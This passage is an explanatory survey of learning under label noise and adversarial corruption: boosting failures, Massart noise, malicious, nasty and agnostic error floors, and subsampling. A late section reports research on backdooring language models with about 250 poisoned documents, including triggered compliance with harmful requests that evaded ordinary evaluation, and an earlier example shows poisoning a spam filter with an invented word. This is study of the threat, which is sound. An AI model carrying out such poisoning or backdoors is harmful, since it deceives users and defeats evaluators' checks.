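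A similar correction works when positive and negative labels flip at different known rates. Diochnos notes that the usual condition is only that the two rates sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed 1/2.

The correction widens the range of the loss, so training needs more data. It can also remove convexity, the property that lets gradient methods find the lowest point without getting stuck elsewhere. The exponential loss e^(−ys) stops being convex when corrected, but the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−ys)) stays convex because the correction only adds a linear term.

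### Random flips can defeat boosting

Boosting combines many simple base classifiers into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known version, chooses the weights to minimise the exponential loss, which depends on the margin z = ys. The margin is positive when the vote is right, and it grows as a correct vote becomes more decisive. *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2009) studies boosters whose loss is convex, never increases with the margin and falls to zero as the margin grows. For every such loss and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, the paper constructs a dataset that the booster learns perfectly without noise, but on which it misclassifies half the examples when labels flip at random at that rate.

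The dataset has four examples in the plane, all with correct label +1. One is at (1, 0), two are at (γ, −γ) and one is at (γ, 5γ), where γ is small. The two base classifiers return the two coordinates, so boosting chooses weights a₁ and a₂ for the score a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. Putting all the weight on x₁ classifies every example correctly.

For AdaBoost's loss with η = 0.2 and γ = 0.01, the example at (1, 0) keeps a₁ small, because its label is −1 a fifth of the time and its loss is then e^(a₁). At a₁ ≈ 0.7, the first coordinate adds only 0.007 to the scores of the other three examples. Only raising a₂ can reduce their loss substantially, and this raises the score of the example at (γ, 5γ) five times as much as it lowers the score of each of the two at (γ, −γ). The average loss is lowest at about a₁ = 0.71 and a₂ = 7.2, where both examples at (γ, −γ) have negative scores. More data would not help,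 because these weights minimise the exact average over all possible flips.

This is consistent with the ranking identity. The correct rule has a noisy error of 20% and the boosted one has 50%, so a learner that minimised the number of mistakes would choose the correct rule. AdaBoost instead minimises a loss that depends on the size of each margin, and this loss is lower for the boosted rule. Long and Servedio also prove that stopping the algorithm early or capping the total weight does not prevent the failure.

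Later authors sometimes drew broader conclusions. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects some of these, including a claim that any method based on a convex surrogate loss is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the restriction to linear separators, not from the losses or the algorithms. The four examples support this argument. If boosting could set the score at each point freely, AdaBoost's loss would be lowest with every score at ½ ln 4 ≈ 0.69, and every prediction would be correct.

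The original paper pointed to boosters that build branching programs instead of weighted votes, and these tolerate random noise. Another option is to give up convexity, as *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) does. In an experiment on a problem that Long and Servedio suggested, its method withstood label noise much better than AdaBoost and LogitBoost.

The corrected logistic loss is convex and also escapes the theorem, since it keeps falling below zero as the margin grows. But a loss can resist noise and still classify poorly. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) studies the accuracy of the linear loss 1 − z, known as the unhinged loss. With weights of fixed length, the best direction for this loss is the average of yx. Random flips shorten this average without changing its direction. Even on clean data, though, that direction can be a poor one. With two positive examples at (0.1, −0.1)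 and two at (0.1, 1), it misclassifies the first pair, although the first coordinate alone would classify all four correctly.

### Flip rates that vary with the input

A uniform flip rate is rarely realistic, since people mislabel ambiguous images more often than clear ones. Massart noise allows each input x its own flip rate η(x), from 0 to a cap η below 1/2. An opponent may choose these rates, and the learner does not know them. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give an equivalent description in which the opponent gains control of an example's label with probability η and can then flip it or leave it correct.

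The amount of data needed hardly changes. When f is compared with a bad classifier h, each label on an input that h gets wrong now agrees with f with probability at least 1 − η. Lowering some flip rates can only help f, so the sample size derived above is still sufficient. For a class of VC dimension d, *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) cites a sample size bound of order d log(1/ε)/((1 − 2η)²ε). That many samples guarantee a noisy error within ε of OPT, the lowest noisy error in the class. OPT is the average of η(x), which may be far below η.

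The same number of examples is enough even if the opponent's choices depend on the examples so far, a result that Diochnos attributes to Robert Sloan. If f beats every bad classifier on the sample when all the labels under the opponent's control are flipped, as they would be under random noise, it still does when the opponent leaves some of them correct. Each label left correct removes one of f's mistakes and at most one of any other classifier's. The argument depends on chance deciding which labels the opponent controls, and an opponent who picks the examples itself can do much more harm.

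Massart noise can change how classifiers rank below first place. The noisy error of h exceeds OPT by the average, over all inputs, of a term that equals 1 − 2η(x) where h is wrong and 0 where it is right. Suppose one classifier errs on 10% of inputs, all with a flip rate of η(x) = 0.4, and another errs on 5% of inputs, whose labels never flip. Their noisy errors exceed OPT by 2 and 5 percentage points, so the first classifier has the lower noisy error despite having twice the true error.

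ERM is unaffected, because f still has the lowest expected error on the noisy labels, but the efficient methods above no longer apply. The correction for statistical queries and the corrected loss both subtract the effect of the noise, which is unknown for a given input under Massart noise.

### Halfspaces under three kinds of label noise

A halfspace is a classifier that labels points +1 on one side of a flat boundary and −1 on the other. Linear programming learns halfspaces efficiently from clean data. In the 1990s, Avrim Blum and colleagues developed a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches any desired true error above zero under random noise.

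For three decades, no efficient algorithm was known for learning halfspaces with Massart noise. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) notes that until recently nobody knew how to guarantee even 49% error efficiently when the noise cap η was 1%. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos gave a polynomial-time algorithm with error at most η + ε on the noisy labels.

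The algorithm is easiest to follow when every input lies at least some fixed distance from the true boundary, which passes through the origin. It uses a convex loss equal to (1 − λ)|s| when the score s has the wrong sign for the noisy label and −λ|s| when it has the right sign, where λ is slightly above η. If r(x) is the probability that the prediction at x disagrees with the noisy label, the average loss at x is (r(x) − λ)|s|.

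1. For the true halfspace, r(x) is at most η, so the loss is negative at every input. The minimum over all halfspaces must therefore be negative too.
2. The halfspace that attains this minimum may be a poor classifier overall. But its r(x) averages less than λ when each input is weighted by |s|, its distance from the boundary. It follows that for some cutoff T, the noisy error among inputs with |s| ≥ T is below λ.
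3. The algorithm estimates a suitable T from data, keeps the halfspace's predictions beyond the cutoff, and starts again on the remaining inputs.

The algorithm outputs a list of halfspaces, each with its own region. Nasser and Tiegel mention a later algorithm that achieves the same error with a single halfspace. Repeating the steps is essential because Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that minimising one convex loss over the whole space can fail to beat random guessing by any useful amount, although one convex loss is enough under purely random noise with the same margin.

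A guarantee of η + ε on noisy error implies different true errors under random and Massart noise. At η = 0.2, a noisy error of 21% implies a true error of about 1.7% under random noise, by the ranking identity. Under Massart noise, it implies a true error of about 21% if very few labels actually flip. In general, the guarantee on true error is only 2η + ε.

Nasser and Tiegel show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can achieve error below η, even if nearly all inputs have clean labels and OPT is close to zero. In their construction, an example has label −1 with probability η, so always answering +1 has an error of exactly η. The inputs look like standard Gaussian noise except along one secret direction, where nearly all the −1 examples fall in intervals that contain no +1 examples. Anyone who knew the direction could therefore classify almost perfectly. But the +1 and −1 examples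 each match so many of the Gaussian's moments that finding the direction takes too many queries, or queries that are too precise. The intervals are where a polynomial is negative, so they become a halfspace when each of the polynomial's monomials is treated as a separate coordinate.

Under a cryptographic assumption, a slightly weaker form of the result holds for all polynomial-time algorithms. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) starts from Learning with Errors, the problem of distinguishing two kinds of samples, each consisting of a random vector and a number y. In the first kind, y is a secret linear function of the vector, in modular arithmetic and with a little noise, while in the second, y is unrelated to the vector. The proof converts the first kind into examples of a halfspace with Massart noise, and the second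 into examples whose labels are almost independent of the inputs. A learner with error well below η would succeed only on the first kind, which would distinguish the two. If Learning with Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient learner can get its error below some constant fraction of η.

These results do not apply when OPT is roughly below one over the number of coordinates. In that case, a sample large enough to learn from has a reasonable chance of containing no flipped labels, so linear programming works.

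Diakonikolas and colleagues cite Amit Daniely's 2016 result that, under arbitrary label noise (the agnostic setting), efficient algorithms cannot do noticeably better than a coin toss, even when some halfspace is almost perfect. The result assumes that a problem about random logical formulas is hard, and later work reached a similar conclusion from the hardness of a lattice problem. The table compares the three settings for arbitrary input distributions, with all errors measured against the noisy labels.

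| Label noise | Best possible error | Efficient algorithms reach | Believed infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, rate η | η | η + ε | Nothing further to gain |
| Massart, cap η | OPT, possibly far below η | η + ε | Below a constant fraction of η; for statistical queries, anything below η |
| Arbitrary | OPT | No useful general guarantee | Noticeably below 1/2 |

Better guarantees are possible if the inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) cites polynomial-time algorithms for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and the 2019 paper reports errors of OPT + ε for that case. However, someone working with real data may not know whether the inputs meet this condition, and the guarantee does not hold if they don't.

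Recent work on testable learning addresses this problem. A testable learner first tests the sample, and must accept it with high probability if the inputs follow the assumed distribution. Whenever it accepts, its classifier must be close to optimal, even if the assumption is false. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) still describes learning without assumptions on the inputs as intractable under both adversarial and Massart-type noise. It studies testable learning of general halfspaces, whereas earlier work on Gaussian inputs covered only those with boundaries through the origin.

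## Training data corrupted by an adversary

An adversary who chooses how to corrupt the training data can make a wrong classifier fit it as well as the correct one. This creates an error floor whose size depends on what the adversary may change. Random label flips create no such floor, because the correct classifier still fits the noisy labels best on average.

### Malicious, nasty and agnostic noise

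In the three standard models, clean inputs come from a distribution D, and a target classifier c\* from a known class gives each one its correct label.

Leslie Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. Each example is a clean draw with probability 1 − η, and otherwise the adversary supplies any input with any label. The adversary cannot choose which examples it corrupts. *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Shen, 2021) gives the usual formal version, in which the adversary has unlimited computing power and can react to everything the learner has done so far.

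Nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, gives the adversary more power. The adversary sees the whole clean sample and then replaces about ηn of the n examples with any examples it chooses. Because it also chooses which examples to replace, it can remove informative ones as well as insert misleading ones.

Agnostic noise affects only the labels. The adversary commits in advance to a possibly random labelling rule that disagrees with c\* with probability at most η on inputs drawn from D.

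True error again counts disagreements with c\*, whereas the halfspace results above used the noisy labels. Blanc (2026) notes in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that this choice matters for agnostic noise. ERM achieves the best possible error against the noisy labels, about η, but its error against c\* can be twice as large.

### Two targets that produce the same data

The lower bounds on error come from an argument in which two different targets lead to exactly the same data. Blanc credits the nasty-noise version to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz. That version works as follows when η = 5%.

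1. Let D put probability 90% on an input u and 2η = 10% on an input v. Take two classifiers in the class that agree on u and disagree on v. Thresholds on a line are enough: if u = 0 and v = 1, the thresholds 0.5 and 1.5 give u the same label and v different ones.
2. Suppose the target labels v as +1. Whenever v appears in the sample, the adversary tosses a fair coin and flips the label on heads. It changes each example with probability 2η · ½ = η, which is exactly its budget.
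3. Suppose instead that the target labels v as −1. The adversary does the same.
4. In both cases the learner receives independent examples, of which 90% are u with its correct label, 5% are v with label +1 and 5% are v with label −1. Any sample, of any size, is equally probable under the two targets.
5. A classifier that commits to one label for v is wrong about v under one of the targets. Its error there is 2η, or 10%.

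This attack works like the midpoint attack on a codeword, except that the halfway point between the two labels is a fair coin flip. Because the adversary changes only labels, the lower bound of 2η on the error holds for agnostic noise as well as nasty noise.

A malicious adversary can add wrong examples at v but cannot alter the clean ones, so v has to be rarer for the attack to work. Suppose D gives v probability η/(1 − η), which is about 5.26% when η is 5%. Clean examples make up a share 1 − η of the sample, so clean copies of v make up a share η. The adversary uses its own share η entirely for copies of v with the wrong label, so the labels at v are again equally likely to be right or wrong. A classifier that assigns v one label has error of at least η/(1 − η) under one of the targets. Michael Kearns and Ming Li established this lower bound.

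Rearranging the formula shows that a learner can guarantee an error of ε only if the malicious noise rate is below ε/(1 + ε), which is 0.99% for a target error of 1%.

Learning also takes many more examples just below that limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that when the noise rate is Δ below the limit, a class of VC dimension d needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. The attack on v explains the first term. If D gives v probability ε, the adversary can no longer quite balance the labels at v, and correct labels there outnumber wrong ones by about Δ of the whole sample. Detecting a bias that small takes roughly (ε/Δ)² copies of v. Since these copies make up a share of order ε of the sample, the whole sample must contain on the order of ε/Δ² examples. For ε = 5%, reducing Δ from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points raises this term from about 50,000 examples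 to 5 million, up to a constant factor.

### Why ERM reaches these floors

ERM matches the lower bounds on error for classifiers that assign one label to each input, without any special defence. Under malicious noise, c\* disagrees only with corrupted examples, of which there are about ηn. The classifier h that ERM returns makes no more mistakes on the sample than c\* does, so it makes at most about ηn. In the worst case, all of these fall on the (1 − η)n clean examples, which gives an error of η/(1 − η) on them. The clean examples are independent draws from D, so with enough of them, every classifier in the class has a true error close to its error on them. The true error of h is therefore at most η/(1 − η) + ε.

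That argument fails for nasty noise because the adversary chooses which examples to remove, so the remaining examples are no longer independent draws. The received sample differs from the original in about ηn places, and h disagrees with the received sample in at most that many, so h makes at most 2ηn mistakes on the original sample. Since the original examples were drawn independently, the true error of h is at most 2η + ε. The same counting argument works for agnostic noise.

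ERM may take too long to run. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a general workaround for malicious noise, also due to Kearns and Li. If an efficient algorithm learns from m clean examples, it can be run on many separate samples of size m until one contains no corruption. At m = 1,000 and η = 0.69%, about one sample in a thousand is clean, so 5,000 runs almost certainly include one on a clean sample. Testing all the resulting classifiers on further data identifies one nearly as good as the classifier learned from the clean sample, since corruption shifts each measured error by only about η. The method is efficient only while η is at most of order (log m)/m.

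Learners of halfspaces can tolerate much more noise when D is well behaved. Shen compares an early result with an algorithm that Pranjal Awasthi, Maria-Florina Balcan and Philip Long published in 2017. The early result assumes nothing about the inputs and tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order ε divided by the number of coordinates. The 2017 algorithm assumes that D is isotropic and log-concave, as the standard Gaussian is, and tolerates a rate that is a constant fraction of ε, which is optimal up to that constant.

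In each phase, their algorithm keeps only the inputs in a narrow band around the current boundary. Corrupted inputs can distort the fit most when they lie far out along some direction, so the algorithm weights the inputs to keep their average squared projection small in every direction nearly perpendicular to the boundary. It then fits a new halfspace to the weighted examples and narrows the band. Shen proved that the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by ε, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm also handles nasty noise if the learner can request a fresh sample in each phase.

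### Classifiers that toss a coin

The lower bound of 2η applies only to classifiers that always give v the same label. A randomised classifier can output +1 at v with probability q. Its error is then 2η(1 − q) under one target and 2ηq under the other, so its worst-case error is smallest at q = ½, where it is η under both. Setting q = ½ also halves the bound of η/(1 − η) for malicious noise.

In this example, the learner can detect that v has conflicting labels. In real data, most inputs appear once or never, so the learner must use the class to determine where to hedge its predictions. In 1999, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee an error below half of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise. They matched that bound only with more examples than there are possible inputs. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension d, they achieved an error of 6/7 of η/(1 − η).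 In April 2026, Blanc presented a learner that comes within ε of the lower bound using on the order of d/ε² examples.

### The loss behind the malicious-noise result

Let h̄(x), a number between −1 and +1, be the classifier's average answer at x. It outputs +1 with probability (1 + h̄(x))/2. For a candidate target c, Blanc defines the loss on a sample as the average over its examples (x, y) of

c(x)y · (2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

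If c agrees with the label y, this expression equals 2 − 2h̄(x)y, which is four times the probability that the classifier gets the example wrong. If c disagrees with y, it equals −2 whatever the classifier predicts. The loss is therefore zero or less exactly when the classifier's expected number of mistakes on examples where c agrees with y is at most half the number of examples where c disagrees with y.

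Let c be the true target. Only corrupted examples can contradict it, so at most ηn examples do. The classifier therefore makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the (1 − η)n clean examples, an expected error rate of at most half of η/(1 − η). The learner doesn't know which candidate is the target, so it looks for a single classifier whose loss is at most zero for every c in the class, which doesn't require knowing η.

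John von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that such a classifier exists. The argument treats the problem as a game in which the learner picks h̄ and an opponent picks c. Because the loss is linear in h̄, the theorem lets the opponent move first by announcing a probability distribution over candidates. If the learner can always answer with a classifier whose average loss over that distribution is at most zero, then some single classifier has loss at most zero against every candidate.

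The learner's answer is easy to find. Let m be the average of c(x) under the announced distribution. The average loss at x is at most zero for both possible labels if

2m/(1 + m) ≤ h̄(x) ≤ 2m/(1 − m).

The lower limit never exceeds the upper one, so a suitable value always exists. If the candidates split evenly at x, the classifier outputs +1 with probability 50%. If they split 55 to 45 in favour of +1, it outputs +1 with a probability between 59% and 61%. If they split 75 to 25, that probability must be at least 83%.

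The classifier must also be simple enough that its behaviour on the sample carries over to D. Blanc builds it from a weighted collection of classifiers in the class. With probability 16/19 it takes the majority vote of seven random draws from the collection, and otherwise it uses a single draw. Seven is the smallest number of draws for which the majority vote is sensitive enough to near-ties, and mixing in single draws corrects a slight excess in sensitivity. To build the collection, the learner repeatedly runs ERM on a reweighted sample to find the candidate with the largest loss, then increases that candidate's weight. About 1/ε rounds are enough, so the method is efficient whenever ERM is.

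Choosing at random among classifiers in the class would not reach the floor. Suppose there are 20 equally likely inputs and every classifier in the class labels exactly one of them +1. At η = 5%, an agnostic adversary can relabel the target's one positive input as −1, so the learner sees only negative labels. Always answering −1 has an error of 5%. Any classifier in the class other than the target is wrong on two inputs, the one it labels +1 and the one the target labels +1. Since the data do not show which classifier is the target, a random choice has an expected error of 9.5% for at least one target.

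### Agnostic noise and nasty noise

For agnostic noise, a randomised classifier could copy the label frequencies. If 70% of the labels at x are +1, it outputs +1 with probability 70%. Its chance of disagreeing with c\* at x then equals the share of wrong labels there, so its overall error is at most η. Copying frequencies directly works only for inputs that appear many times. Blanc gets the same error for any class of finite VC dimension by requiring only that, for each c in the class, the average of c(x)(y − h̄(x)) is negative or close to zero. Researchers on algorithmic fairness introduced this much weaker condition, called multiaccuracy, to prevent systematic bias against particular groups.

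No single learner can achieve the lowest possible error under both malicious and agnostic noise. Suppose 10% of a sample consists of the point v labelled +1 and 5% consists of v labelled −1. If a malicious adversary with η = 5% inserted the −1 labels, the learner must predict +1 at v with probability at least 3/4 to achieve the optimal error of 2.63%. If an agnostic adversary with η = 10% produced the +1 labels, the learner must predict +1 with probability at most 2/3 to keep its error within 10%. A malicious adversary must insert one example for each wrong label and leaves the correct ones in place, so a majority of +1 labels is stronger evidence that +1 is correct under malicious noise than under agnostic noise.

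Under nasty noise, Blanc's malicious-noise learner has an error of at most 3η/2 + ε. It still makes at most ηn/2 mistakes in expectation on the remaining clean examples. In the worst case, it also misclassifies all ηn examples that the adversary removed, for a total of 3ηn/2 on the original sample.

No learner can do better without knowing D. Suppose η = 5%, inputs A and B each have probability 5%, and thousands of other inputs share the remaining 90%. The adversary replaces nearly all copies of B with copies of A that carry the wrong label, and gives the few remaining copies of B the wrong label too. A now makes up about 10% of the sample and its labels are split about evenly, so the learner can only guess, which adds 2.5% to its expected error. B now looks like any of the thousands of rare inputs, almost all of which have correct labels. A learner that trusts those labels gets B wrong,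 which adds another 5% and brings the total to 7.5%. A learner that distrusts them does worse on the other inputs.

If the learner knew D, it would detect that an input with probability 5% was almost missing. It would then reduce the error to 5% by tossing a coin on B as well as A. Blanc proves that a learner that knows D can achieve error η + ε in general. For each candidate target, the learner estimates how many examples the adversary must have changed, counting both the labels that contradict the candidate and the inputs that appear more often than D predicts. It then finds a classifier whose disagreement with each candidate is no larger than that estimate.

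A learner can use trustworthy unlabelled data instead of full knowledge of D, although the bound requires slightly more unlabelled examples than labelled ones. It is not known whether an efficient algorithm can do this, even with ERM as a subroutine.

The table gives every floor at η = 5%. Each figure is for the worst-case target and distribution, and "D known" means the learner is given the distribution.

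| Noise at η = 0.05 | Classifier commits to one label | Randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious | η/(1 − η) = 5.26% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 2.63% |
| Agnostic | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |
| Nasty, D known | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |
| Nasty, D unknown | 2η = 10% | 3η/2 = 7.5% |

### Inputs of high probability

The gap between the last two columns exists only because D can put a lot of probability on a single input. When the contested 10% of the distribution is all on v, one coin toss decides whether a fixed classifier is wrong on all of it or none of it. If the 10% is instead spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, the learner can toss a coin once for each input and keep the results. This gives an ordinary classifier that always answers the same input the same way. About half of its 1,000 answers are wrong, so its error is close to 5%, and with 95% probability it lies between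 about 4.7% and 5.3%.

Blanc proves in general that if no input has probability above p_max, fixing the coin flips in advance adds an error of at most order √(p_max ln(1/δ)), with probability 1 − δ. The lower floors therefore also apply to deterministic classifiers when inputs rarely repeat, as with photographs. When a single input makes up 10% of the data, someone could usually check its label by hand.

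### Low average error and targeted harm

These lower bounds all concern average error, and they are tiny when η is tiny. But an adversary may care about only a few inputs, and average error is then a poor measure of the harm.

Suppose an adversary adds 250 spam emails to the million emails used to train a spam filter. Each added email contains an invented word and is labeled "not spam". The corrupted fraction is 0.025%, and so is the error floor for malicious noise. Suppose also that the class is flexible enough to contain both an accurate filter and a copy of it that lets through any email with the invented word. No clean email contains the word, so the two filters classify every clean email the same way. The copy also fits the 250 added emails, so ERM chooses it over the accurate filter. The copy's error under D is no higher than the accurate filter's, but anyone who knows the word can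 get any email through.

More clean data does not help. Even with 100 million clean emails, the two filters tie on all of them, so ERM still chooses between them by their errors on the 250 corrupted emails. It would choose the copy even if only one email were corrupted.

This changes if the word sometimes occurs in clean data. Suppose one clean email in 10,000 contains it and is spam. A million emails then include about 100 that count against the copy, fewer than the 250 that count in its favour. Ten million include about 1,000, so ERM chooses the accurate filter. The adversary therefore needs a fixed fraction of the data to control how the filter classifies inputs that occur naturally, but only a fixed number of examples if the inputs never occur in clean data.

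### Poisoning language models with a fixed number of documents

A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether something similar happens when large language models learn from web text. These models are not binary classifiers, and their training is not exact ERM, so the argument about the spam filter doesn't guarantee that it does. Earlier experiments had assumed that the adversary controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the new study, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length the team used.

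In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model saw about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents at random into the training text. These documents were meant to install a backdoor, making the model produce gibberish only when the input contained a particular trigger phrase. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 72 models.

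The team measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the text that a model generated with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

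The number may have stayed constant for either of two reasons. Additional clean text may barely weaken the backdoor, or it may weaken it while larger models compensate by learning from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the usual text vary the amount of clean text at a fixed model size. The attack worked about equally well in those runs, which favours the first explanation, at least over a fourfold range of clean text.

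In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. Here the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. The share of corrupted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had seen. When many corrupted examples arrived in the same training batch, the model needed more in total. The team suggests that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on corrupted data. This may also explain why one document is not enough, although it would be for ERM.

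The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that included examples of complying with harmful requests when a trigger was present. With the number of corrupted examples fixed, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success rate. Tests with GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results. An ordinary evaluation could miss the backdoor, because without the trigger the Llama model still refused harmful requests and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

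These results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a deployed assistant. The team did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive later safety training, and earlier evidence on this is mixed. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, though how much depended on how the corrupted examples had been mixed in. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and harmful actions that depend on context might take more examples to teach. Nobody has shown that the number of examples needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

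## What the corrupting adversary can see

Malicious, nasty and agnostic noise differ in what the adversary may change and in how much of the sample it sees first. On a binary channel, an adversary who sees the whole codeword can do far more harm than one who sees nothing. In learning, seeing the sample usually matters less, because the learner can collect extra data and train on a random subset that the adversary cannot predict.

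### Two versions of each adversary

Blanc and Valiant compare pairs of adversaries, one adaptive and one oblivious, with the same cost for each change. The adaptive adversary alters the sample, at an average cost of at most 1. The oblivious adversary alters the distribution D. Before sampling, it fixes a possibly random rule for changing each possible example, with an expected cost of at most 1 on a draw from D. The learner then receives independent draws from the resulting distribution D′.

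The nasty adversary's oblivious counterpart may choose any distribution D′ within total variation distance η of D, which means that the probability of any event differs by at most η between D and D′. Other cost functions give other pairs of adaptive and oblivious adversaries.

| Permitted change | Adaptive adversary | Oblivious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Replace examples | Nasty noise: replaces a fraction η of the sample | Chooses any D′ within total variation distance η of D |
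| Change labels only | Relabels a fraction η of the sample | Agnostic noise |
| Remove examples | Deletes a fraction η of the sample | Removes a share η of D's probability |
| Add examples | Sees the clean examples, then adds its own as a fraction η of the total | Mixes D with a distribution of outliers that has weight η |

Malicious noise belongs with the models in which the adversary adds examples, because the examples it leaves unchanged are still an independent clean sample. The adversary sees earlier examples but not later ones, so malicious noise falls between the adaptive and oblivious versions of those models.

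### An attack that depends on seeing the sample

One of Blanc and Valiant's examples shows what an adversary can gain from seeing the sample. A learner draws 300 values uniformly at random from a list and wants to know whether the list contains 10,000 values or a million. The shorter list is an unknown selection from the same million values. The learner can tell the lists apart by counting repeats. The 300 draws form 44,850 pairs, so the shorter list produces about 4.5 matching pairs on average and the longer one about 0.045.

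An oblivious adversary who can remove half of the distribution cannot hide this difference. Removing half of the longer list raises its average to 0.09, and no removal can make repeats less frequent on the shorter list.

An adaptive adversary can look at 600 draws and delete 300. If the draws come from the shorter list, which has 10,000 values, only about 18 pairs match. The adversary deletes the duplicates and then other draws at random until 300 different values remain, so the learner receives 300 different values whichever list is in use. The attack works until the learner receives nearly 8,000 examples, when the draws from the shorter list contain too many duplicates to delete.

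Suppose the adversary sees 200,000 draws and deletes 100,000, and the learner picks 300 of the rest at random. With the shorter list, the remaining examples include at least ten copies of each value on average, so a random 300 contain about four or more matching pairs on average, whichever examples the adversary deleted. With the longer list, the adversary can raise this average to at most about 0.18. The adversary could remove the repeats from one set of 300 examples, but it can't remove them from most of the possible sets of 300 among 100,000, so the learner can use the same test as before.

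### The subsampling theorem

Blanc and Valiant prove that this method works for every statistical task and every cost function that gives each example finitely many possible replacements. Let A be any algorithm that takes n examples. The learner collects m examples, which the adversary may corrupt after seeing them, and then runs A on a uniformly random n of them. It is enough for m to be of order

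n⁴(ln b)²/α⁴,

where b ≥ 2 is the largest number of values that any one example can have after corruption, and α is a tolerance. Consider any bad outcome, such as a classifier with error above ε. The adaptive adversary can cause it with a probability at most α higher than the oblivious adversary could if A simply ran on n examples. If A is efficient, the new algorithm is too.

An adversary who can only flip binary labels or delete examples has b = 2, so m does not depend on the number of possible inputs. If the adversary can substitute any possible example for the original, b is the number of possible examples, and ln b grows in proportion to the number of bits in each example.

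The bound is polynomial but very large. For n = 100, b = 2 and α = 10%, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, before multiplying by a constant factor. The list example needed far fewer, so the formula may greatly overestimate the number needed for a particular task. Blanc and Valiant suggest that practitioners who cannot tell which kind of adversary they face should try subsampling anyway.

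### Why a random subset removes the advantage

Some adaptive adversaries cannot be matched with a single oblivious adversary that produces the same subsets, so the obvious proof fails. For example, suppose D is a fair coin and the adversary can change up to half of the sample. An adaptive adversary can turn the rarer side into the more common one, so that the sample is all heads or all tails, with equal probability. Any two examples then always match, which independent draws from a distribution that gives both heads and tails cannot guarantee.

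But an oblivious adversary can toss one coin in advance and commit to "always heads" or "always tails", which produces the same data. Randomising does not make the oblivious adversary stronger, because at least one of the two fixed choices does as much harm as their average.

The general proof finds a similar random choice for any adaptive adversary.

1. Reveal a random k of the m corrupted examples. Blanc and Valiant strengthen a result called the pinning lemma to show that, for some k of order at most n² ln b/α², a random n of the remaining examples are then nearly independent of one another. In the coin example, revealing one toss is enough.
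2. The revealed examples carry little information about the rest of the clean sample. They provide at most k ln b units of information about the other m − k clean examples together, so a typical one of these still has almost the distribution D if m is large enough. The changes to it are therefore close to ones that an oblivious adversary could have afforded.
3. Whatever the revealed examples are, the subset usually looks like n independent draws from some permitted D′. The adaptive adversary has done no more than choose D′ at random, and some fixed D′ does at least as much harm.

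The second step has to hold for all n examples in the subset at once, which requires m to be of order n²k(ln b)/α². Substituting the value of k gives the formula in the theorem.

### Keeping the training data secret

Blanc and Valiant also conclude from the theorem that private data, which the adversary cannot see, is not much more robust than public data, if the learner can obtain the larger sample. The learner must still hide its choice of subset until the adversary has finished, because an adversary who knew which n examples the learner would use could concentrate all its corruptions on them.

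On a channel, the sender and receiver had to share a secret permutation before transmission to get a similar benefit, but a learner can make its random choice after the corruption and doesn't need to share it. The learner can also throw away most of its examples, because they all come from the same distribution, whereas a receiver who threw away most of a codeword would lose the message unless the code had a very low rate.

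Hiding the training data from the adversary does not remove the error floors either. The adversary who poisoned the spam filter with an invented word could have written all 250 emails without seeing any of the other training data.

### Tasks where seeing the sample still costs the learner

Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant study a learner that estimates the length of a list drawn from N possible values while an adversary deletes examples. They show that the learner can estimate the length to within a constant factor from about √N examples if the adversary is oblivious, but needs about N if the adversary is adaptive, ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner must therefore roughly square its sample size, so no general theorem could replace n⁴ with anything much below n².

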